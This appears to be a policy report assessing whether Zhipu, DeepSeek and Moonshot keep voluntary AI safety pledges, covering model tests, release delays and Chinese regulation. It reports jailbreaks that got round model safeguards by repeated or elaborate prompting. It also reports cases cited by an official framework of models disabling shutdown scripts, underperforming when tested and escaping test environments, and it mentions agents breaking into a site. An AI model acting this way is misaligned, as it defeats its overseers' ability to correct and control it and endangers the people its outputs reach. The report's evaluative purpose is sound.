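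CAICT's president presented the framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and a research institute for the electronics industry. CAICT's announcement lists no company among the presenters. In it, CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice, but doesn't specify whether they signed this text or the earlier one.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest do not name any company that signed the framework. DeepSeek's missing signature would be significant if Alibaba and Tencent had signed, but CAICT may not yet have asked companies to sign. The second explanation fits CAICT's announcement better, although CAICT has not publicly said whether it is correct.

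If the reader is correct that DeepSeek took part in the disclosure exercise, the company was still cooperating with CAICT seven months after signing. The reader linked to AIIA's website as evidence, but the comment is anonymous, and CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies. Either way, the dispute is a poor basis for saying that DeepSeek had abandoned its commitments.

### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

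DeepSeek may have been doing more safety testing than its publications suggest. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, Vincent Chow (2025) of the South China Morning Post reported that the company's tests covered cyberattacks and self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself. He cited one person familiar with the matter who asked not to be named.

DeepSeek did not publish the results or respond to Chow's request for comment. Chow could not establish when the tests took place or which models they involved. The story is plausible but unconfirmed, because it rests on a single anonymous source. The reported tests covered the kinds of risk that CAICT had been encouraging companies to study.

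If the account is true, the tests could help DeepSeek meet its promise to red-team models before release. Commitment II doesn't require a company to publish the results, and testing for cyberattacks goes beyond the subjects it prioritizes. But any tests DeepSeek ran after releasing a model would not meet the promise.

The transparency commitment is harder to judge. If the tests found nothing alarming, a general description of the model might be enough. If they found that a model could break into networks or copy itself, omitting this from the documentation would violate the commitment. The public cannot tell which is the case because the results are unpublished.

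In Commitment VI, signatories also promised to study frontier risks and publish the findings. Keeping all of the self-replication findings private is difficult to reconcile with that promise, because self-replication was a new and fairly specialised subject, close to the "uncontrollable elements" that signatories had agreed in 2024 to study. On a narrow reading, DeepSeek could argue that the promise covers research papers and not routine tests before a release.

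DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. A signatory that did what DeepSeek did would meet part of the duty to assess severe risks, but it would still break its commitment to publish a framework with thresholds. Without that framework, outsiders could not compare the results with a limit set in advance. Similarly, Zhipu has told the Future of Life Institute that it tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but it has not published a framework that explains which results would stop a release.

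The Seoul text recognises the need to keep some details from attackers, but that need doesn't justify publishing nothing. A company could publish the risks it tested for, its overall conclusion and the safeguards it added without giving attackers instructions. Chow notes that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish such findings, while Chinese companies have not.

Publishing such results is possible in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released an analysis of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, along with the framework described earlier. The lab ran the tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest. But a private company that reports a dangerous result about its own product risks losing customers and attracting regulators' attention. The state-backed lab's example therefore doesn't show that publishing would be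 easy for DeepSeek.

### How American companies did on an earlier pledge

American companies have also been slow to show how they keep voluntary promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can do. Several reappeared in the Seoul text.

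Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the commitments. One question was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point on a question only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

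The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

The full text of the paper gives slightly different averages from the abstract, including 22.9 per cent for weight security instead of 17 per cent. The abstract's figure is consistent with the paper's other results, but 22.9 per cent is too high to be. Only five companies scored anything on the three weight security questions, and none scored more than two. Even if all five had scored two, the average would have been only about 21 per cent.

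Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, scored 74 per cent on average, compared with 41 per cent for the others. The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes guidance for this purpose. But its members were also large developers, most of which had more to disclose and more staff to write it up. The study can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that an industry body such as AIIA improves compliance.

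Scoring by public evidence has a serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. Most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low score. This is especially likely for weight security, because describing defences in detail may make them easier to defeat. The 17 per cent average reflects how little companies had disclosed about protecting their weights and may understate how well they protected them.

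The method can also be too generous. Companies that did not make audio or image models automatically received points for labelling such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

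DeepSeek would have received no points for its reported tests under this method, because Wang and colleagues did not count leaks or press reports. Zhipu might have earned a few points for its survey answers, though no one has verified them. An English-language search could also miss much of what Chinese companies publish, including the entries on AIIA's website. The American average is therefore not a fair benchmark for the AIIA signatories, and nobody appears to have scored them the same way.

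The study does suggest a fairer way to judge CAICT's exercise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a pledge, describing what they did to meet each part of it, and that outsiders be able to verify the report. The White House created no system for monitoring its commitments, whereas CAICT obtained disclosures from most of its signatories after seven months. Those disclosures still lack outside verification, and there is no evidence of what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

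## Zhipu's 2026 model releases compared with its promises

Zhipu released two flagship models with open weights in the summer of 2026. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, within days of first offering the model to subscribers, but in August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the new model was much better at hacking. Zhipu had signed the same pledges before both releases, so the pledges alone can't explain the difference.

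### GLM-5.2

Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use GLM-5.2 before anyone could download it. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), an article on a small technology site, noted on 14 June that Zhipu had not yet released the weights or the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model can do. The weights followed on 16 June, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The gap of a few days seems unrelated to safety. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it or sell access to it.

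SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, then tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which can serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A refusal rate of zero shows that the model was willing to help, but it does not show that its help would let someone cause harm. Vaccine researchers also have good reasons to ask some dual-use biology questions. But a developer that had trained its model to refuse dangerous requests would expect at least a few refusals across two such fields. The result suggests that Zhipu had done little of this training, or that the training had not worked.

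The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in more detail. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The institute used two kinds of test:

- The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.
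- The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The main one imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 7-month figure is weaker than the 4-month one because it comes from only a few simulated networks, none of which had active defenders. AISI warned that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains that April. Both Chinese models were cheaper to run than their closed equivalents. One long attack attempt cost about $46 with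 GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

The safeguards on both Chinese models did almost nothing to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by repeating the request a few times. This makes SaferAI's finding more credible, at least for hacking, since AISI did not test biology.

Still, GLM-5.2's ability to carry out attacks was limited. On average, it stalled around step 11 of the 32-step attack. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the challenges in two sets that required many linked steps. It often scouted the target or gained initial access but then failed to get further.

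It is hard to say whether any of this broke a promise. Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.2 was not frontier AI, since CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Even if the Seoul commitments applied, a model that cannot finish an attack on an undefended network might fall below a reasonable threshold for hacking ability. The missing safety framework is the one clear breach, and its absence makes other breaches hard to establish.

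On the "appropriate" open-source measures in the AIIA commitments, Zhipu could reply that users would soon have undone any refusal training. That is a fair point about the downloaded model, but refusals would have stayed in place in the version on Zhipu's own servers, where users cannot change the weights.

### Tang Jie's case for openness

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, defended its approach in a July 2026 memo to staff, according to a Bloomberg News report published in Business Standard. Bloomberg's reporters had seen the memo. Tang argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers. He wanted to make advanced AI as widely accessible as possible instead of leaving it to a select few, and GLM-5.2 was his company's main example. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that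 the timing was awkward, because Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

The evidence supports part of this argument. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential code to a foreign company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model-sharing site used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, according to Inc. Russia. Openness also helps outsiders to test a model. The British government's AISI tested how well GLM-5.2 could hack without using Zhipu's own service, which is roughly the kind of oversight Tang had in mind.

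Even if the oversight finds a problem in a released model, Zhipu cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or add filters to them, and AISI notes that this loss of control is permanent. CAISI adds in its report on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulative prompts.

Tang's argument therefore depends on defenders gaining more from the same model than attackers do. That may be true of a model that finds flaws well but exploits them poorly, because software makers can fix the flaws they know about. The argument becomes less convincing as models get better at carrying out whole attacks, especially against hospitals or small firms that are slow to install fixes. Neither the memo as reported nor the tests of GLM-5.2 show which side gains more. A month later, Zhipu introduced some barriers of its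 own.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Zhipu used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to further training. The largest gains were in hacking. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, according to company figures in My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On ExploitGym, another benchmark of attack skills, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 completed 29.

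Zhipu said these abilities had grown faster than it expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model for security work.

Zhipu took three precautions. It delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks for more safety testing and hardening, which Inc. Russia describes as limiting the model's use in attacks while keeping its value for defence. It added a layered filter to the hosted version to block riskier requests without disrupting ordinary programming. It also reserved the most sensitive offensive functions for verified users through its Cybersecurity Trusted Access programme.

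At the same time, Zhipu offered open-source developers free security audits and free use of the model through its Shield of Open Source programme. The company reasoned, much like Tang, that if a few organisations hold the most powerful weapons, everyone should have access to the best defence. Inc. Russia reports that no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as the reason for delaying a release.

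Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, two weeks after launching the model. In a statement quoted in 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part.

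It is unclear what the hardening involved. Zhipu may have trained the model to refuse more requests, removed some of its attack skills, or tested it and found that no changes were needed. The difference matters once people can download the model, because refusal training is easy to undo, while restoring a missing skill requires training the model in it. If the launch version and the published weights scored the same on ExploitBench, that would show the hardening had not reduced the underlying ability. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

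No one outside the company seems to have confirmed that the hardening works, either. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* cautions that the security results are Zhipu's own and not an independent certification. The vetted partners could provide some independent evidence, but only if Zhipu let them publish it.

The filter and the access programme both run on Zhipu's servers, so neither protects a downloaded copy of the model. After 28 August, someone without verified status could download GLM-5.3 and use whatever offensive abilities remained in it. The main obstacle is cost, since the model has about 744 billion parameters and IlSoftware.it notes that even compressed versions need substantial hardware. An amateur would probably still use a hosted service, where a filter can help, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency could afford to run its own copy.

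Other companies can also host GLM-5.3, but the new licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer it as a service to others. This covers the largest cloud companies, which could bring the model to the most users. However, the revenue limit is badly aimed as a safety measure because it exempts smaller hosts, which are more likely to run the model with no filter.

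AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a chance to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. That lag is 4 to 7 months, so the two weeks added little to it. The value of the extra time depends almost entirely on how Zhipu and its partners used it.

Zhipu nevertheless came closer to keeping its Seoul promises with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2. It identified a severe risk, assessed it before publishing the weights and told the public why it was waiting. It would also have had trouble arguing that the pledge did not apply, because it had placed GLM-5.3 level with two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

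The Seoul commitments require a company to assess risks before it deploys a model at all, but customers began using GLM-5.3 on 14 August, while the extra assessment was still under way. Zhipu had clearly done some testing by then, since it published hacking scores at launch. But it announced a release date before the assessment was finished, which gave the impression that it already expected to pass.

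### GLM-5.4

Zhipu changed its release procedure for its next flagship, GLM-5.4. The model appeared in the company's coding subscription on 23 November 2026, before any formal announcement, according to 吕 (2026), *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Zhipu said it would publish the weights once it had finished hardening the model, but gave no date. Xataka adds that the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, was also to wait for a safety evaluation.

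Dropping the fixed date is an improvement in one respect, because a developer that has promised weights in two weeks is under pressure to release them even if the tests go badly. A developer that waits for the work to finish can take longer or never publish. But the public also has a less specific promise to check. With GLM-5.3, anyone could see on 28 August that Zhipu had kept its word.

Zhipu opened the API on 2 December at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*. If Zhipu kept to its plan, it had completed the safety evaluation by then, but it does not seem to have released the weights with the API. Treating the two releases separately makes sense for safety, because only the release of the weights is irreversible. It also makes commercial sense, because nobody else can sell access to a model whose weights are private.

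Xataka favors a commercial explanation. It argues that Zhipu once gave away models to attract attention and, now that its models are well known, wants to charge for the best ones, with safety as the official reason. It points out that Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with open weights from the first day. This fits Xataka's view, but a cautious company might also release a weaker model sooner.

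### Moonshot, which signed neither pledge

Moonshot is a useful comparison because it builds open-weight models about as capable as Zhipu's but has signed neither pledge. If the pledges made a large difference, Moonshot should be noticeably less careful than Zhipu.

For much of 2026, Moonshot and Zhipu looked about equally careless. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better at hacking than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, though well behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting and that its safeguards did not stop it. Testers found similar behavior in GLM-5.2, and Zhipu had signed both pledges.

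Another problem became public in September. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, had found in July that it could jailbreak two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, with elaborate instructions that got around their restrictions. Ghosh, in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, describes how the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would have worked. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the matter internally, was talking to Mindgard, and welcomed testing by outsiders.

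Mindgard needed a jailbreak, so these models did have some restrictions. SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2 is in one way worse, because that model refused none of the requests it was given. But the two tests used different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

On 24 October, Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and exercises. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, the company said the model scored 81.0 per cent on its internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. The model still scored higher than its predecessor, and nobody has independently verified the figures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

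This precaution suits an open model better than a filter does, because its effect remains in the weights after someone downloads them. Moonshot also disclosed how much difference it made, which Zhipu does not appear to have done for GLM-5.3. The difference was modest, less than ten percentage points, and a determined user could train some of the missing skill back in.

Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model can do. This is only an aim, and the threshold is loose because it rises every time a competitor releases something more dangerous. Still, Moonshot has said publicly what it would not release, and Zhipu has yet to do so. A company can evidently do this without having signed any commitment.

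### Why Zhipu became more cautious

The simplest explanation is that GLM-5.3 was more dangerous. Its ExploitBench score had more than doubled, and a company with an unchanged policy might well publish the weaker model at once and hold back the stronger one. The Seoul pledge is meant to work this way, and it may have had some influence through the internal threshold that Zhipu described to the Future of Life Institute. But Zhipu publicly attributed the delay to the model's abilities, and Moonshot's conduct shows that a Chinese developer can become more careful about hacking without a pledge.

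Outside criticism fits the timing of the delay better. Within about a week of the GLM-5.2 release, two security firms had rated the model on a par with leading American ones at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, and AISI published its own the same month. Zhipu had probably seen some of this before August. But Tang was still arguing against technological barriers in July, after the first warnings, and the known precautions for GLM-5.3 deal only with hacking. If SaferAI's findings had been the main cause, Zhipu would probably have announced something about biology as well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills on 17 August, too late to have caused the delay, which Zhipu had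 announced three days earlier.

Concern in the Chinese government may also have influenced Zhipu. Beijing was reportedly already considering limits on foreign access in July, which would have given Zhipu a reason to show that it could manage the risks itself. More specific measures came after the GLM-5.3 release. On 14 September a national standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, with a separate category for cybersecurity risks that includes autonomous attacks, according to OhmyNews. The draft export controls on AI hacking tools followed in October, about a week before Moonshot announced its own precautions. Government pressure is therefore a stronger explanation for Moonshot than for Zhipu. Officials could have spoken to Zhipu privately in the summer, but there is no public evidence that they did.

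Zhipu most likely modelled its precautions on those of American companies. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu's verified access and free audits closely resemble these arrangements, and Inc. Russia describes Shield of Open Source as China's first answer to Glasswing. The programmes also help sales, because restricting a model for its hacking ability advertises that ability, and business customers may prefer a supplier that seems responsible.

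Commercial motives don't fully explain how Zhipu released GLM-5.3, because two weeks of exclusive sales would not have earned it much and the free audits cost it money. They explain more about the release of GLM-5.4, where the delay has no fixed end and paying customers had access from the start. Zhipu most plausibly chose the August delay because it had a more dangerous model, faced more scrutiny, and had an American example to copy. The pledges may have made that choice easier, but there is less evidence for their influence than for any of these three factors.

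## What pushes a Chinese company to keep or ignore a pledge

A company that breaks the Seoul or AIIA commitments faces no penalty under either text, but it may face other consequences, such as losing a regulator's approval or a customer. These pressures are fairly strong for work that Chinese law also requires, such as content testing and data protection, and weakest for the promise to withhold a dangerous model, which is also the most expensive one to keep.

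### What CAICT can offer or withhold

CAICT can't fine a company or block a product, so its influence comes from its other work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as central to national AI standard-setting and safety evaluations as well as to corporate commitments. A company that ignored the pledge would still deal with CAICT when it wanted to influence a standard or do well in a safety evaluation.

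Standards probably matter most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Wei Kai of CAICT among the four vice-chairs of a standards group that first met on 31 March. The other three come from a police research institute, a state centre for security testing, and CNCERT, which coordinates China's response to network attacks. A developer that helps write a standard can argue for tests its models already pass. CAICT could make it easier or harder for a company to join such discussions, but it holds only one of the group's five leadership posts.

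CAICT also tests models. In a January 2026 report, it published its security results for coding models in full for the first time, according to Concordia AI. Publishing results lets CAICT reward careful developers and embarrass careless ones. But testing a finished model can't show whether the company has a working safety team or would cancel a release. Official testing also concentrates on everyday faults. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a new benchmark for concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

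Third, CAICT can offer companies a route to the industry ministry, which matters to those that want to influence policy. But CAICT also needs the companies. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ZTE and 360 among the alliance's 29 vice-chairs at the time. All six later signed the AIIA commitments. An alliance is unlikely to shame its own senior members, and CAICT can hardly claim that the pledge covers the industry if they leave. When about four signatories took no part in the 2025 disclosure exercise, CAICT's report did not name them.

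CAICT is therefore most effective at getting companies to sign pledges, attend meetings and describe their procedures. There is no public case of it withholding a test or a committee seat from a company for breaking a pledge.

### Filing and security assessment

For a company that sells access to its models, an order from the internet regulator to suspend a service is a far greater threat than a bad grade from a foreign non-profit. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots. The regulator can order a suspension if a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem.

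The assessment relies heavily on question banks, and the 2024 standard that CSET translated sets the pass marks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last rule stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

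The filing system gives the AIIA promise to red-team some legal backing, because a company that did no red-teaming would struggle to pass the required tests. That backing is narrow, since the tests mainly cover what a model says, especially about politics. A model could easily pass and still be able to plan an attack on a power grid. Promises on personal data, network security and the labelling of AI-generated content have firmer legal support because other binding rules cover those subjects.

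The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore give the regulator no general right to inspect a model during training, when a Seoul signatory should already be checking the model against its thresholds. A company that both publishes a model's weights and runs a service must file for the service, but that filing does not cover people in other countries who use the weights.

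Even within China, the company, model version, function and test conditions in a filing may not match how someone deploys the model, according to *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, an article by the Chinese law firm Han Kun about AI in robots and other devices. The article adds that checking language output alone can't show whether an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, will act on a mistake.

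Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the internet regulator, acknowledged some of these gaps in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He said China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If the state does not yet test guardrails routinely, it can't know whether a company's promised safeguards work.

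Chinese law can also discourage openness. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The rules partly support the Seoul promise to share sensitive details with the home government, but they do not support the promise of public transparency.

Colville also describes a public list of software flaws found by Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu said the flaws were all already public, but it later removed the list from its website and announced that future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that the government controls whether companies can disclose such findings. Zhipu may have acted voluntarily, and there are good reasons to keep unpatched flaws from attackers. But a company that wants to publish what its models can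 do has to consider disclosure rules as well as its pledge.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the most detailed official guidance on the risks in the pledges, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 worked on the framework with research institutes and companies, under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

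Framework 3.0 is guidance, so a company can't be fined simply for ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company that had ignored a risk listed there would find it hard to claim after an accident that nobody could have foreseen the risk. Wen is an outside expert, though, and it isn't yet clear whether regulators will use the document this way.

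TC260 wants companies to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it spreads, and to match their precautions to the grade. An appendix sets out five levels, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. This grading is more structured than the "realistic" baselines in the AIIA commitments.

Grading of this kind suits a hospital deciding how closely to supervise a diagnostic tool. It is harder to apply to open weights, because the developer doesn't know at release who will use the model or for what. The Seoul commitments handle this better in principle, since a threshold for hacking ability applies before anyone has chosen a use. A company can also use a grade to decide how much care to take, but the grade doesn't set a point at which the company should stop, as a Seoul threshold is supposed to.

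Official thinking on loss of control has become more specific with each version of the framework. The 2024 version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). The 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle. In Framework 3.0, TC260 cites behaviour that has already occurred, including models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The preface also says that AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

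The section on agents covers more ordinary failures. An agent may have permissions it doesn't need, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has altered, or store false information in its memory. OhmyNews reports that the remedies include giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running.

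Official guidance now gives more attention to loss of control, whereas the 2025 framework for companies dropped its only direct reference to it. A company's regulator now has a list of what to ask about, even if the company has promised nothing about loss of control.

The weak point is checking whether companies keep their pledges. An official from a research institute that helped draft Framework 3.0 told CCTV News that assessment should combine company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. This would improve on CAICT's unverified disclosures, but the interview includes no schedule for the checks and no explanation of what would happen to a company that failed one. The Standard describes a regime that relies on developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, but not on the independent monitors inside companies that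 Anthropic has proposed.

Some of this guidance may soon become binding. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard. That would be a significant change, because most Chinese AI standards are only recommended. It would cover how companies build and run agents, which is closer to product safety than to the question in the Seoul commitments of whether to release a frontier model at all.

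### Does a pledge become law?

A company has a practical reason to comply with a pledge early if the pledge is likely to become regulation. Singer thinks the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes came from the alliance's joint pledge and working-group recommendations of 2019 and 2020.

AIIA released a draft of the joint pledge for comment on 31 May 2019. The draft, as translated by New America, has 18 short articles and names no penalty. Signatories would make their systems explainable, protect privacy, take special care of minors' data and keep testing algorithms for discrimination. The final version may differ.

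The algorithm rules took effect in March 2022 and the deepfake rules in January 2023. Some of their content resembles the draft:

| Subject | 2019 draft pledge | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Make algorithmic logic explainable and traceable | Encourage companies to make ranking and recommendation rules more transparent |
| Discrimination | Test algorithms so that they don't discriminate by race, gender, age and similar traits | Ban unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's habits |
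| Minors | Strengthen privacy protection | Ban recommendations that could harm minors or encourage addiction |
| Filing with the regulator | Not mentioned | Required for services that could shape public opinion |
| Turning off personalised recommendations | Not mentioned | Users must have the option |
| Labels on deepfakes | Not mentioned | Required where content could mislead the public |

The resemblance is real but mostly limited to general principles that were common at the time. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, had adopted principles on transparency and fairness that month. The draft has no counterpart to the provisions with the most force, and it doesn't mention deepfakes or recommendation systems.

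Singer's claim is therefore too strong if it rests on the pledge alone. It may hold for the separate working-group recommendations, which could have been more specific. The industry ministry also helped issue both sets of rules, so CAICT's ideas could have reached the rules through the ministry. A more cautious version of his argument is that the alliance's early work showed which subjects the state cared about, and regulators then wrote the binding requirements themselves.

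The draft called for systems that humans could supervise and promptly take over. The closest later parallel is the May 2026 policy on agents, which leaves the final decision to users. The pledge is unlikely to have caused this, since the two texts are seven years apart.

This history suggests that the AIIA commitments on testing, data and agents are the most likely to become law, since regulators already work on those areas. It gives companies no reason to expect a duty to halt. The AIIA text doesn't include one, so regulators would have to add it themselves, as they did with filing.

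### Investors and customers

Zhipu's Hong Kong listing puts it under legal pressure that most Chinese start-ups don't face. Hong Kong law makes directors and others liable to investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus, and the people responsible can also face criminal charges. After listing, a company may commit an offence if it knowingly or recklessly publishes false information that is important enough to affect investors' decisions.

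These laws could make a safety promise more costly to break, but only if the company repeats it to investors. It is unclear whether Zhipu's listing documents mention either pledge. Zhipu risked little by making an unsupported claim in a survey that it had published a safety framework. If it made the same claim in a prospectus, an investor could have grounds for a legal claim if they could show that the statement was false, material and connected to a loss.

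An investor who bought Zhipu shares because of its growth would struggle to prove that a missing safety document caused the loss. Lawyers can also replace a factual claim such as "we have published a framework" with "we aim to follow international best practice", which is almost impossible to disprove. Securities law may therefore lead a company to say less about safety rather than do more.

Business customers have more immediate power because they can switch suppliers. They can test a model before buying, ask how it stores their data and watch for failures. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argues that adopting the new recommendations will win companies users' trust. The argument is plausible for data leaks and unreliable agents, which hurt customers directly.

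Customer pressure is a much less plausible reason for a company to keep a pledge on severe misuse. If a criminal uses a developer's open model to attack a hospital, the attack harms the hospital and not the firms that buy coding help from that developer. Customers might even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. There is no public sign that Zhipu has lost business because it has no safety framework.

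Employees can see more than investors or customers, including the results of tests that the company never publishes. But Colville notes that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy and withhold details of their internal safety tests. An employee who knew that a company had ignored a dangerous result would have few safe ways to report it.

### The cost of delay and the priority on growth

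Delay is expensive because new models are soon replaced. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 a little over 14 weeks after GLM-5.3, so the two-week wait for GLM-5.3's weights took up about a seventh of the model's time as the company's newest flagship. Zhipu reduced the loss by selling access to the hosted version throughout the wait.

A company that kept the strictest Seoul promise would lose far more. It would have spent months of researchers' time and computing power on a model it could neither sell nor develop further. Its competitors would face no such limit unless they had made and kept the same promise. Moonshot has signed neither pledge, so Zhipu can't assume its own restraint would keep a dangerous ability off the market.

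Government policy adds to the pressure to release models. In Framework 3.0, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight but calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). CAICT opens its January 2026 safety report with the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims to spread AI throughout society, and presents safety as a way to make this growth sustainable. This view of safety gives companies a reason to fix faults that would discourage users, but a weak reason to abandon a profitable model.

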